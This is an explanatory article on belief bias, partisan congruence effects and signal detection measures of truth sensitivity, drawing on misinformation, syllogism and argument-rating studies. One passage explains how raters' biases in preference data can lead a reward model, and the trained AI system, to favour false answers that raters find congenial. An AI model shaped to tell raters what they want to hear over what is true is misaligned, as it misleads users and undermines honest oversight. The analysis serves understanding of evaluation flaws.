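# How Judges' Prior Beliefs and Identities Affect Whether True Claims Out-Persuade False Ones

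## What does it mean for truth to have an advantage before a judge?

People usually do better than chance at judging whether a claim is true, but they also tend to favour claims that fit what they already believe or flatter a group they belong to. Psychologists have studied both tendencies with news headlines, logic problems and political arguments. These tendencies also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers train and check their systems partly by asking people which of two answers is better. How often people choose the true answer depends partly on who they are.

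Here, a *judge* is anyone who decides which claim or argument is right, such as a participant in an experiment, a debate judge, or a person paid to compare a chatbot's answers. The *truth advantage* is the extra chance that a judge accepts or sides with a claim because it is true, other things being equal. Nobody perceives truth directly, so the advantage has to come from features that true claims tend to have, such as details that check out or consistency with other things the judge knows.

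The proviso "other things being equal" requires that true and false claims come from similar sources and be equally welcome to the person judging them. Many studies of fake news show false statements under the name of a dubious outlet and true statements under the name of a mainstream one, so a participant can do well by reading the outlet's name and ignoring the story. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) set out to avoid this confound in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. True and false claims are also seldom equally welcome to the person judging them.

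### Prior beliefs and stakes

A *prior belief* is how likely the judge thought a claim was before seeing the argument or evidence. A *stake* is a reason to want one answer to be true, such as group loyalty, self-image or money. People confuse the two because they often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone who feels sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a strong prior but no stake. A parent waiting for a child's test results may have no idea what they will be but desperately want them to be good. A party member who reads that her party's leader took a bribe probably has both, because she already thought well of him and would hate the story to be true.

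*Congruent* claims fit the judge's prior beliefs or group identity, and *incongruent* claims conflict with them. Either a prior or a stake can make a claim congruent, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two. Gawronski, Ng and Luke treat congruence as a claim's fit with a person's whole network of political beliefs, including good opinions of her own party's politicians and bad opinions of the other's. A headline can therefore be congruent for a reader who has never seen it before.

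The *congruence effect* is the greater acceptance of congruent than of incongruent claims. Many papers call it partisan bias or myside bias. It takes separate evidence to show that people have a stake in what they believe, though the word "bias" can suggest that they do. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival explanations of the effect. One is motivated reasoning, in which people protect their beliefs and their standing with those who share them, because it feels good to have a cherished belief affirmed and bad to have it threatened. The other is that people hold strong priors and weigh each new claim against them, which doesn't require any such feelings. Both explanations predict that a Democrat will believe more pro-Democrat headlines than a Republican will.

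Judges may also misreport what they believe. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* distinguishes honest partisan disagreement from "cheerleading", in which people claim to believe something they know is false but would like to be true. An experimenter who records only the answer "true" or "false" cannot tell these cases apart.

These cases call for different remedies. Better evidence should help a judge who has a mistaken prior and no stake in the answer. It may do less for a judge who badly wants a particular answer. The cheerleader already knows the truth and needs only a reason to say it.

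### Four kinds of claim

A claim can be congruent and true, congruent and false, incongruent and true, or incongruent and false. An experiment needs all four kinds, in known proportions, to measure the truth advantage and the congruence effect separately.

Research on online games that "inoculate" players against misinformation by showing them weakened examples of it illustrates why studies need to test true claims as well as false ones. Players accept fewer false claims after the games. But *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, 2024) cites a reanalysis suggesting that players became more reluctant to accept claims in general, including true ones, and no better at telling the two apart. A study with only false claims would have counted this as a success. The original studies also did not vary whether the claims fit players' existing views,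 so we don't know whether players became more suspicious of all claims equally or mostly of those they disliked anyway.

For their first experiment, Gawronski, Ng and Luke collected real headlines from news and fact-checking sites and dropped those whose truth seemed too widely known. In a pilot study, 120 conservatives and 120 liberals rated each headline's slant on a seven-point scale from very pro-Democrat to very pro-Republican. The team kept a headline only if both groups, on average, placed it clearly on the same side. They then matched pro-Democrat and pro-Republican headlines for familiarity, so that neither party's supporters would recognise more of them. This left 60 headlines, 15 in each of the four cells, which participants saw without a source. A pro-Republican headline counted as congruent for Republicans and incongruent for Democrats. Because the same headline served in both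 roles, a quirk of its wording could not be mistaken for an effect of congruence.

Outside the laboratory, true and false claims do not favour each political side equally often. *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions* (Garrett and Bond, 2021) found that US conservatives were less able than liberals to distinguish truths from falsehoods, and attributed this partly to the information environment. In Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), Garrett said that both groups make errors that favour their own side, but that much more of the misinformation in circulation supports conservative positions. Two people who judge claims in the same way can therefore hold different numbers of false beliefs because they encounter different claims.

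### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating the two tendencies. It grew out of wartime and post-war work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise, and psychologists later applied it to perception and memory. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, 2022) argues for applying it to true and false news.

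When a judge answers "true" or "false" to a claim, there are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is a true claim that the judge calls true, and a *miss* is a true claim that the judge calls false. A *false alarm* is a false claim that the judge calls true, and a *correct rejection* is a false claim that the judge calls false. The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that the judge calls true. Neither rate is enough by itself to measure how well a judge distinguishes true claims from false ones, because a judge who calls every claim true has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

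In this theory, every claim gives the judge an impression of how true it seems, which can be pictured as a point on a line. True claims land further to the right on average, but some true claims sound absurd and some false ones sound obvious, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. *Truth sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *acceptance threshold* is the point beyond which the judge says "true".

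Both quantities can be worked out from the two rates. Let z(p) be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

where c is the acceptance threshold, counted from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative c belongs to someone who says "true" readily, a positive c to a sceptic. Batailler and colleagues give some extreme cases. A judge with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 4.65. A judge with 99% of both has a c of −2.33, and a d′ of zero.

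Many studies report a simpler measure, *discernment*, which is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. With yes-or-no answers, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Discernment usually rises and falls with d′, but it also shrinks when judges become very strict or very lenient. A judge who accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a discernment of 38 percentage points and a d′ of 1. A much stricter judge who accepts 16% of true claims and 2.3% of false ones also has a d′ of 1, so he separates truth from falsehood equally well, but his discernment is only 14 points.

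In these terms, the congruence effect is how much lower the threshold is for congruent claims than for incongruent ones. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research built on this idea, which treats truth sensitivity, the overall threshold and the congruence effect as three separate sources of false belief. Sensitivity could also differ between congruent and incongruent claims, but the difference seems to be small. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* estimates the effect of political agreement at about 0.66 on overall readiness to believe and about 0.08 on the ability to tell true from false.

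The gap in thresholds describes the pattern of a judge's answers but doesn't show how she reached them. She may have decided to apply a double standard, or she may apply a single standard but find every congruent claim more plausible by a fixed amount. Her answers would be exactly the same in either case.

### When a welcome falsehood beats an unwelcome truth

The truth advantage and the congruence effect are now on the same scale, so we can compare their sizes. If zero is the centre of the curve for false claims, the curve for true claims is centred at d′. We assume that both curves have the same spread, as the usual version of the theory does. We also assume that d′ is the same for congruent and incongruent claims. Congruent claims must pass a threshold t₁, and incongruent claims a threshold t₂.

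The chance that the judge accepts a claim depends only on how far the centre of its curve lies above the relevant threshold. For a congruent falsehood that distance is 0 − t₁. For an incongruent truth it is d′ − t₂. The judge accepts congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths when

−t₁ > d′ − t₂, or, rearranged, t₂ − t₁ > d′.

This is the crossover condition: the gap between the thresholds has to exceed truth sensitivity. The judge's general credulity has dropped out. Moving both thresholds up or down together changes all four acceptance rates, but it leaves the order of these two alone. (If sensitivity does differ between congruent and incongruent claims, the d′ that counts in this formula is the one for incongruent claims. If the curves have different spreads, the crossover falls somewhere else and the simple rule fails.)

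Suppose, using invented numbers, that d′ is 1, the congruent threshold is −0.1 and the incongruent threshold is 1.2. The gap between the thresholds is 1.3, so the condition holds.

| Kind of claim | Centre of curve minus threshold | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent truth | 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1 | about 86% |
| Congruent falsehood | 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1 | about 54% |
| Incongruent truth | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | about 42% |
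| Incongruent falsehood | 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 | about 12% |

True claims beat false ones by 32 points among congruent claims and by about 31 among incongruent claims, so a researcher who compared claims only within each side would correctly report that this judge favors the truth. But for the same judge, false congruent claims beat true incongruent ones by 12 points.

On the scale that published studies use, with zero at the midpoint between the curves, the same thresholds are c = −0.6 and c = 0.7. A judge with no stake in the answer would also set these thresholds if she thought beforehand that about 65% of the congruent claims and 33% of the incongruent ones were true, and combined that prior with her impressions by the rules of probability. Measured gaps fall on both sides of the crossover. One of the main experiments by Gawronski and colleagues gives a gap of 0.80 against a d′ of under 0.6,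 whereas Hubeny and colleagues report 0.90 against 1.21 for statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Arguments with two sides

One could object that there is no reason to compare a congruent falsehood with an incongruent truth, since they are different claims and may be about different things.

In a two-sided argument, a judge with political leanings usually has to compare claims that differ in both truth and congruence. If the question is whether a tax cut raised employment, one answer is true and the other false, and one is congruent with her leanings and the other incongruent. She therefore compares either a congruent truth with an incongruent falsehood or an incongruent truth with a congruent falsehood. The within-side comparison, where truth does so well, rarely arises. It occurs when the judge has no leaning on the question or when both answers suit her equally, as when allies disagree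 about which of two polls favorable to their side is accurate.

The model extends to this case if we also assume that the judge picks whichever answer clears its own threshold by more, or misses it by less. If her impressions of the two answers vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. With the invented numbers above, she picks the true answer about 95% of the time when it suits her and about 42% of the time when it doesn't. (The match with the 42% in the table is a coincidence.) A judge with the same d′ and no gap between thresholds would pick the true answer about 76% of the time, whether or not it suited her.

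The independence assumption is doubtful, since a strong case for one answer often makes the other look worse. Dropping it would change the percentages but not the crossover, because the true answer would still have a less than even chance of winning exactly when the gap exceeds d′. The new material that arguments supply could matter more. Good advocates may raise d′ by bringing out evidence the judge would have missed, or widen the gap by reminding her whose side she is on. The formula takes d′ and the gap as given, so it can't predict which effect a real exchange will have.

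Much of the training of modern AI systems relies on this kind of choice. A language model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person, the rater, marks the one she prefers. Developers collect many such choices, called *preference data*, and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which tends to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. They then adjust the original model so that it produces answers with higher scores. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the system on the preferences directly.) Nobody has to establish which answer is true in this basic procedure. It favors true answers only to the extent that raters prefer them, and raters' prior beliefs and stakes also influence their choices. On a question where the raters mostly lean one way and the gap between their thresholds exceeds their d′, the reward model will tend to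 score a false answer they find congenial above a true one they don't, and further training will push the system towards the false answer. Raters who lean in opposite directions may offset one another, depending on the mix.

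## Do people judge logic by whether they believe the conclusion?

Political claims make it hard to separate the effects of prior beliefs from those of identity, because people with opinions about politics usually identify with a side too. Logic problems work better because they can be about topics like police dogs or vitamin tablets, where participants know what is true but have little reason to care. Participants judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the right answer doesn't depend on their politics or on whether the conclusion is true.

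The usual problem is a *syllogism*, an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories of thing. A syllogism is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Here is a valid one:

> Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

If there are cheap cigarettes, and nothing cheap is addictive, then those cigarettes are not addictive. The conclusion follows, though hardly anyone believes it. (A valid argument can have a false conclusion as long as at least one of its premises is false too.) Now keep both premises and change the conclusion:

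> Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

People know this conclusion is true, since heroin and gambling are addictive. But the argument is invalid. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false.

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone who did this consistently would get both of these problems wrong.

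### The experiments of Evans, Barston and Pollard

Psychologists had reported belief bias since the 1920s, but many early studies had weak statistics or badly worded problems, and some researchers thought the effect was small. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reported three experiments with better controls.

Evans and colleagues were particularly concerned that differences in how people read the premises could look like belief bias. People often read "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A", but familiar content can stop them. For example, nobody reads "All dogs are animals" as meaning that all animals are dogs. The study therefore used only premises of the forms "No A are B" and "Some C are B", which mean the same thing when reversed. Its believable and unbelievable conclusions also used the same words in a different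 order, as in the cigarette example. A separate group of 32 people rated how believable the conclusions were on a seven-point scale, and the believable ones averaged about 6.1 and the unbelievable ones about 3.1.

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each solved four problems, one for each combination of validity and believability. The premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written in the style of a current affairs article. Participants were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in this experiment and the next two.

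| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, participants were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

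Experiment 2 tested whether the set-up had caused this. One group saw the premises without a passage, another thought aloud while solving the problems, and another didn't have to explain their answers. The pattern was much the same in every group. In Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues stressed that participants should say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end of the instructions. Participants still got only 43% of the conflict problems right.

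In all three experiments, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. This resembles the crossover described earlier, where a welcome false claim persuades more than an unwelcome true one. The margin was 46 points in Experiment 1 (92% against 46%) but only four points in Experiment 2.

Belief also affected people's answers more when the argument was invalid. In Experiment 1, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 points for valid arguments and by 84 points for invalid ones. The increases were 24 and 53 points in Experiment 2, and 38 and 61 points in Experiment 3, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This also means that validity made less difference to people's answers when they believed the conclusion. Psychologists call this the interaction between logic and belief, and most theories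 of belief bias are attempts to explain it.

### Why would belief matter more for invalid arguments?

People may accept conclusions they believe and examine the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion, an account called *selective scrutiny*. If so, validity should make no difference to how often they accept believable conclusions. In Experiment 1 it made none, and participants accepted valid and invalid believable conclusions 92% of the time. In the later experiments, though, they accepted believable conclusions 20 and 24 percentage points more often when the conclusions were valid, so at least some people were checking the logic.

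The recordings of participants thinking aloud are also awkward for selective scrutiny. If the account were right, people should go on to consult the premises much more often when they find a conclusion unbelievable. They mentioned the conclusion and neither premise in 43% of problems with believable conclusions and in 38% of those with unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues judged this difference far too small to produce the interaction. And consulting the premises didn't cure the bias. Among participants who started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion, 54% still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. (What people say while solving a problem may partly be rationalization, as Evans and colleagues acknowledged, so this evidence is suggestive.)

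The *misinterpreted necessity* account attributes the bias to a misunderstanding of the question. The premises of an invalid argument can either contradict its conclusion or leave it open, and in these experiments they always left it open. If participants don't realize that they should answer "no" when a conclusion might be true but needn't be, they can't decide from the premises, so they rely on what they know about the world. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) still treated this account and selective scrutiny as the two main explanations of the interaction.

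Misinterpreted necessity explains why belief has such a large effect on invalid arguments. But it implies that belief should have no effect on valid arguments, because their conclusions follow from the premises, and belief changed acceptance of those by between 24 and 46 percentage points. It also implies that people should accept fewer invalid, believable arguments when the instructions about necessity are clearer. Yet participants accepted 67% of these arguments after the stricter instructions of Experiment 3, compared with 66% in Experiment 2.

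Some participants probably rejected valid arguments because a premise seemed strange, without getting as far as the logic. A defender of the account could point to this, since a valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise (or premises that can't sensibly go together). But Evans and colleagues doubted that odd premises were the main cause of the rejections, because 70% of those who worked from the premises to an unbelievable conclusion correctly accepted it.

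*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes *mental-model theory*, according to which people imagine a situation where the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true there too. With the cigarette premises, someone might picture a few cheap, harmless cigarettes next to some expensive heroin. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is true in that picture. If she finds the conclusion believable, she stops and answers "valid". If she finds it unbelievable, she tries to imagine another situation where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. She is therefore better at catching invalid arguments when she doesn't believe their conclusions.

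The theory explains responses to valid arguments less well. A valid argument has no counterexamples, so a person who searches properly should accept it however absurd its conclusion. Yet between 38% and 54% of participants rejected the valid, unbelievable arguments. Their searches may have gone wrong, but it is unclear why the mistakes so often agreed with their beliefs. The theory can explain why belief would matter more with some logical forms than others, since some premises fit more situations. *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001) reported that the effects of belief did vary with logical form.

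*Selective processing theory* is similar, except that people look for a situation that confirms the conclusion if they find it believable, and for one that refutes it if they don't. An invalid argument of the open kind has situations of both sorts, so people tend to find whichever they look for. This again predicts a large effect of belief on invalid arguments and little effect on valid ones. *Transitive-chain theory* makes the opposite prediction about accuracy, which is that people should reason worse about unbelievable statements because these are harder to hold in mind and combine.

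Dual-process accounts distinguish fast, effortless thinking from slow thinking that draws on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. In the *default-interventionist* version, people first judge quickly whether the conclusion is believable, and slower logical analysis may then correct that judgment. In the *parallel-processing* version, people evaluate belief and logic at the same time and have to resolve any conflict between them.

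People do seem to notice when logic and belief conflict. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. The slowing is hard to explain if people consult only their beliefs, because they would then have no reason to slow down. A default-interventionist can say that the slow answers come from people whose logical analysis intervened. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* used the time people spent inspecting the problems to argue for a parallel model, in which people notice the conflict and take time to resolve it.

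A more direct test is whether logic interferes with judgments of believability. In *When fast logic meets slow belief* (2017), participants judged whether a conclusion was valid on half the trials and whether it was believable on the other half. Logic has little chance to interfere with judgments of believability if people always process belief first, but it can if they process both in parallel, at least when the logic is easy. The results favored the parallel model. Neither model predicts much about acceptance rates without a further assumption about how often logic or belief prevails when they conflict.

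### Does belief affect reasoning, or only the readiness to say "valid"?

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the interaction was a measurement mistake and that these theories had nothing to explain.

Researchers had calculated the interaction by subtracting percentages. In Experiment 1 of Evans and colleagues, validity raised acceptance by 92 − 92 = 0 points for believable conclusions and by 46 − 8 = 38 points for unbelievable ones, so the interaction is 0 − 38 = −38. This calculation assumes that a percentage point reflects the same amount of reasoning ability anywhere on the scale. But two judges with equal truth sensitivity can have very different gaps between their acceptance rates for true and false claims if one is stricter (see the earlier comparison of discernment and d′). If believing a conclusion only makes people more willing to say "valid", the subtraction can produce an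 interaction even though they reason equally well about believable and unbelievable conclusions.

Whether this has happened depends on how hits (accepting valid arguments) and false alarms (accepting invalid ones) change together as a judge becomes more lenient. Researchers can test this by asking for confidence ratings, say from 1 for "very sure invalid" to 6 for "very sure valid". Counting only the 6s as acceptances gives the hit and false-alarm rates of a very strict judge. Counting the 5s and 6s gives the rates of a slightly more lenient one, and continuing down to the 2s gives five pairs of rates to plot. The line through these points is called a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate makes sense if the line is straight and each relaxation of the standard adds as many percentage points of hits as of false alarms, but signal detection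 theory predicts a curve.

Dube, Rotello and Heit found curves. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions also fell on the same curve, so people were equally good at detecting validity in both cases. They concluded that belief lowers the acceptance threshold, a shift known in this literature as *response bias*, but does not affect sensitivity. If they were right, most of the theories above were wrong, since nearly all of them predict that belief changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

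Switching from percentages to d′ doesn't by itself remove the interaction. The acceptance rates from Experiment 2 of Evans and colleagues give a d′ of about 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. But d′ assumes that the two bell curves have equal spreads, and Dube, Rotello and Heit found that their data didn't fit this assumption. They used a version of the theory that lets the spreads differ, which requires confidence ratings. Most studies from the previous thirty years had collected only "valid" and "invalid" answers, so in their view much of that research needed to be redone.

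Klauer and Kellen reanalyzed both the new data and older data and disagreed on nearly every point. They argued that the ROC is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier experiments. They defended a model that Klauer and other colleagues had published a decade before, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. Belief can affect both the detection and the guess. By their analysis, this model described the old data significantly better than the signal detection model, and the new data somewhat better. They also thought that Dube, Rotello and Heit's results fitted the misinterpreted necessity account, and that belief bias was more than response bias.

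The shape of the ROC does not settle whether belief affects accuracy. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* looked at arguments built on "if... then" statements, such as the claim that petrol prices will rise if oil prices do. The ROCs were almost perfectly straight, as Klauer and Kellen would expect, but belief still changed how readily people said "valid" without affecting their accuracy.

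Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, addressed the worry that the threshold account requires people to keep changing their standard from one problem to the next. They varied believability within the same people in one experiment and between separate groups in another. The threshold moved in both experiments, but sensitivity didn't. Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, let participants answer "I don't know". Their results supported an effect on how people respond but were inconclusive about whether belief also changes how well they reason.

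### The meta-analysis

Trippas and colleagues did the largest analysis, using the individual answers of 993 people from 22 datasets with confidence ratings. They suspected that earlier researchers had been misled by pooling different people's answers. For example, if two participants both have a sensitivity of 1, but one is strict and the other lenient, their thresholds might be 1.5 and 0 above the centre of the curve for invalid arguments. Averaging their hit and false-alarm rates gives a sensitivity of only 0.76, lower than either person's. If people's thresholds vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling can make accuracy seem to differ when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

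Trippas and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimated separate values for each person, type of syllogism and study. Discriminability, a relative of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with margins of error that overlapped almost completely. Dube, Rotello and Heit were therefore right that, on average, belief does not affect accuracy. They seem to have been wrong about the spreads, which were close to equal once the model took differences between people into account. When Trippas and colleagues pooled the data in the old way, the unequal spreads reappeared for unbelievable conclusions. Researchers can thus use the simpler theory to reanalyze plain "valid" or "invalid" answers from older studies, provided they have each person's answers.

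The same analysis estimated the perceived strength of each kind of argument, on a scale where 0 and 1 are a participant's lowest and highest cut-offs between ratings. The averages were 1.05 for valid, believable arguments, 0.79 for valid, unbelievable ones, 0.62 for invalid, believable ones and 0.32 for invalid, unbelievable ones. Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions therefore seemed stronger than invalid arguments with believable ones, the reverse of the order in all three of the 1983 experiments. The difference is modest, and the studies varied a good deal in their instructions and difficulty. Still, it suggests that the famous 92% from Experiment 1, which came from 24 students answering one problem of each kind, is a bad guide to how people usually do.

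### Good reasoners and poor reasoners

Believability could affect different people's accuracy differently even if it has no effect on average. *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the effect in that research required higher cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time.

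Researchers can also look for such differences with a forced choice, in which participants must pick the valid argument out of two whose conclusions are equally believable. A general readiness to say "valid" can't help them choose, so any remaining effect of belief must be on their reasoning. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reported no such effect in its first two experiments but did in the next three, where it depended on participants' cognitive ability and thinking style.

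Trippas and colleagues also reanalyzed one large study from their collection in which 182 participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The tempting answer is 5 days, but the correct answer is 100 days, because each worker takes that long to make one widget. The 111 people who got at least one question right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who got none right had a slightly higher d′ for believable conclusions (0.55) than for unbelievable ones (0.49).

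The better reasoners behaved roughly as mental-model theory predicts, detecting validity more accurately when they didn't believe the conclusion. The weaker reasoners, if anything, fit transitive-chain theory, but the difference belief made to their accuracy was too small to put much weight on. The better reasoners were more accurate than the weaker ones whether or not they believed the conclusion, though their advantage was smaller when they did, so these results don't show that clever people are more biased.

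Some common measures can't pick up these distinctions. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021) uses four pairs of syllogisms, each with one problem where logic and belief agree and one where they conflict. A person scores a point of bias for each pair in which she gets the conflict problem wrong and the other one right. Someone who answered entirely by belief would score 4, but someone with no belief bias who answered by tossing a coin would still score 1 on average. A middling score could also come from a shifted threshold or from poor reasoning.

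### Belief without a stake

Trippas and colleagues point out that belief bias differs from motivated reasoning in that the beliefs involved don't matter much to the people who hold them. The conclusions in the 1983 experiments were about whether police dogs are highly trained, vitamin tablets are nutritional or millionaires are rich. A student at Plymouth Polytechnic probably had little to lose by admitting that an unbelievable conclusion about millionaires followed from its premises. Cigarettes are a possible exception, since a smoker might like to hear that some of them aren't addictive, but that wish would have pushed her towards accepting the unbelievable conclusion.

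Participants were told to assume the premises and say only what followed from them, so their knowledge of cigarettes and police dogs was irrelevant, but it still affected their answers. We therefore can't defend them as we can sometimes defend people who doubt an unlikely headline, since people judging whether a headline is true should consider what they already know. The conclusions were about things people feel nearly certain of, and weaker beliefs may well have less influence.

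People go easy on arguments for things they already believe, even when they don't care about them. Choosing judges with no stake in the answer is therefore not enough to remove the influence of belief. For the same reason, when partisans go easy on arguments for their own side, we can't attribute all of that leniency to partisanship.

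## Do prior beliefs outweigh argument quality in everyday disputes?

Hardly anyone argues about politics in syllogisms. A person who thinks abortion should be legal might mention women's health or the right to decide about one's own body, but neither point guarantees the conclusion. Logicians would call nearly all such arguments invalid, yet some are clearly better than others. Because quality here is a matter of degree, researchers have to choose their own criteria for a good argument.

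Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, of University College London, compared the effects of prior beliefs and argument quality in three experiments, reported in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025). American participants first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal or that cancel culture is bad for society, from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read one argument for or against each claim and rated its quality. Good arguments gave statistics or explained causes, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition (Hedrih, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, 2025). Before the first two experiments, 49 other people compared the good and bad versions side by side to confirm that the good ones seemed better.

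Participants preferred good arguments to bad ones, but their preference for arguments they agreed with was stronger. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was roughly three times the effect of quality. In the second, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, in case stating them first had suggested that their opinions were supposed to count. The results were the same in either order.

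### How large is the effect of belief?

Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, give more detailed figures, from 152 people. They wrote three kinds of 75-word argument. A good argument for legal abortion explained how the *Roe v. Wade* ruling had balanced a woman's rights against those of the unborn child. An authority-based one relied on then-President Joe Biden's support for abortion rights. An inconsistent one began and ended with points in favor but included, in the middle, the objection that abortion treats human lives as disposable.

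On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above authority-based ones. Ratings also differed by about 0.325 points for each step on the seven-point belief scale. Over the six steps from one end of that scale to the other, the difference was about 1.95 points, roughly a third larger than the largest effect of argument quality.

This comparison uses people with extreme opinions, and its result depends on how bad the bad arguments are. We can use the same figures for people with milder views. If someone judges one argument for a claim and one against it, and the two sides' arguments are equally good on average, she will rate her own side's argument about 0.65 points higher for each step between her belief and the middle of the scale.

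| Her belief | Bonus for her own side | Prefers her side's inconsistent argument to a good opposing one? | Prefers her side's appeal to authority to a good opposing argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the middle | 0.65 | No | No |
| Two steps | 1.30 | Yes | No |
| Three steps ("extremely" true or false) | 1.95 | Yes | Yes |

Prior beliefs outweigh argument quality for people with strong opinions, but people with mild opinions should usually prefer the better argument, even when it supports the other side.

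Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, repeated the task with 112 people and only good and inconsistent arguments. The full effect of belief was 1.2 points and the effect of quality was 0.68, both smaller than before, but belief still had the larger effect. These replications come from the same research group and use similar materials, but older work by other researchers had similar results. Stanovich and West (1997) had participants rate one-sentence arguments and, as Deans-Browne and colleagues note, found that beliefs predicted the ratings better than the arguments' quality did. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also cite Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) among the studies in which people judged arguments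 partly by their prior beliefs.

Most of the eight claims are about what ought to happen, so neither side is true or false in the way a news headline is. These experiments measure an advantage for good arguments. That advantage helps true claims only if there are better arguments for them than for false ones.

### Can people with strong beliefs still tell good arguments from bad?

Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people rated arguments on their own side higher, but marked down the bad ones there by about as much as they did on the other side. They found no sign that the gap between ratings of good and bad arguments shrank as agreement rose, which would happen if people stopped caring about quality once they agreed with a conclusion. The 2025 replication found the same.

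Deans-Browne and Singmann got a different answer in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023) when they converted the six-point ratings into verdicts of "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory. By this measure, d′, people were better at telling good arguments from bad when they held stronger beliefs about them, which nobody had predicted. In some studies of syllogisms, people had been worse at detecting validity when they believed the conclusion. The two analyses of everyday arguments can disagree because d′ depends on both the average gap between people's impressions of good and bad arguments and how scattered those impressions are. If impressions are less scattered among strong believers, the same gap gives a higher d′. Deans-Browne and Singmann left open which method is better.

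Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, avoided having to convert ratings by asking for a yes-or-no answer. Students read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence and decided only whether the reason supported the claim. One argument with a supporting reason was that spanking doesn't work, because families who spank young children end up spanking them just as often later. An argument without one was that television violence causes real violence, because children who watch it often comment on the shows.

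In the first experiment, with 40 students who held firm beliefs on both topics, belief had no detectable effect on d′ but did affect the acceptance threshold. Students were more willing to say that a reason supported a claim when they believed the claim, whether or not the reason was relevant. Most recent research on syllogisms has found the same pattern.

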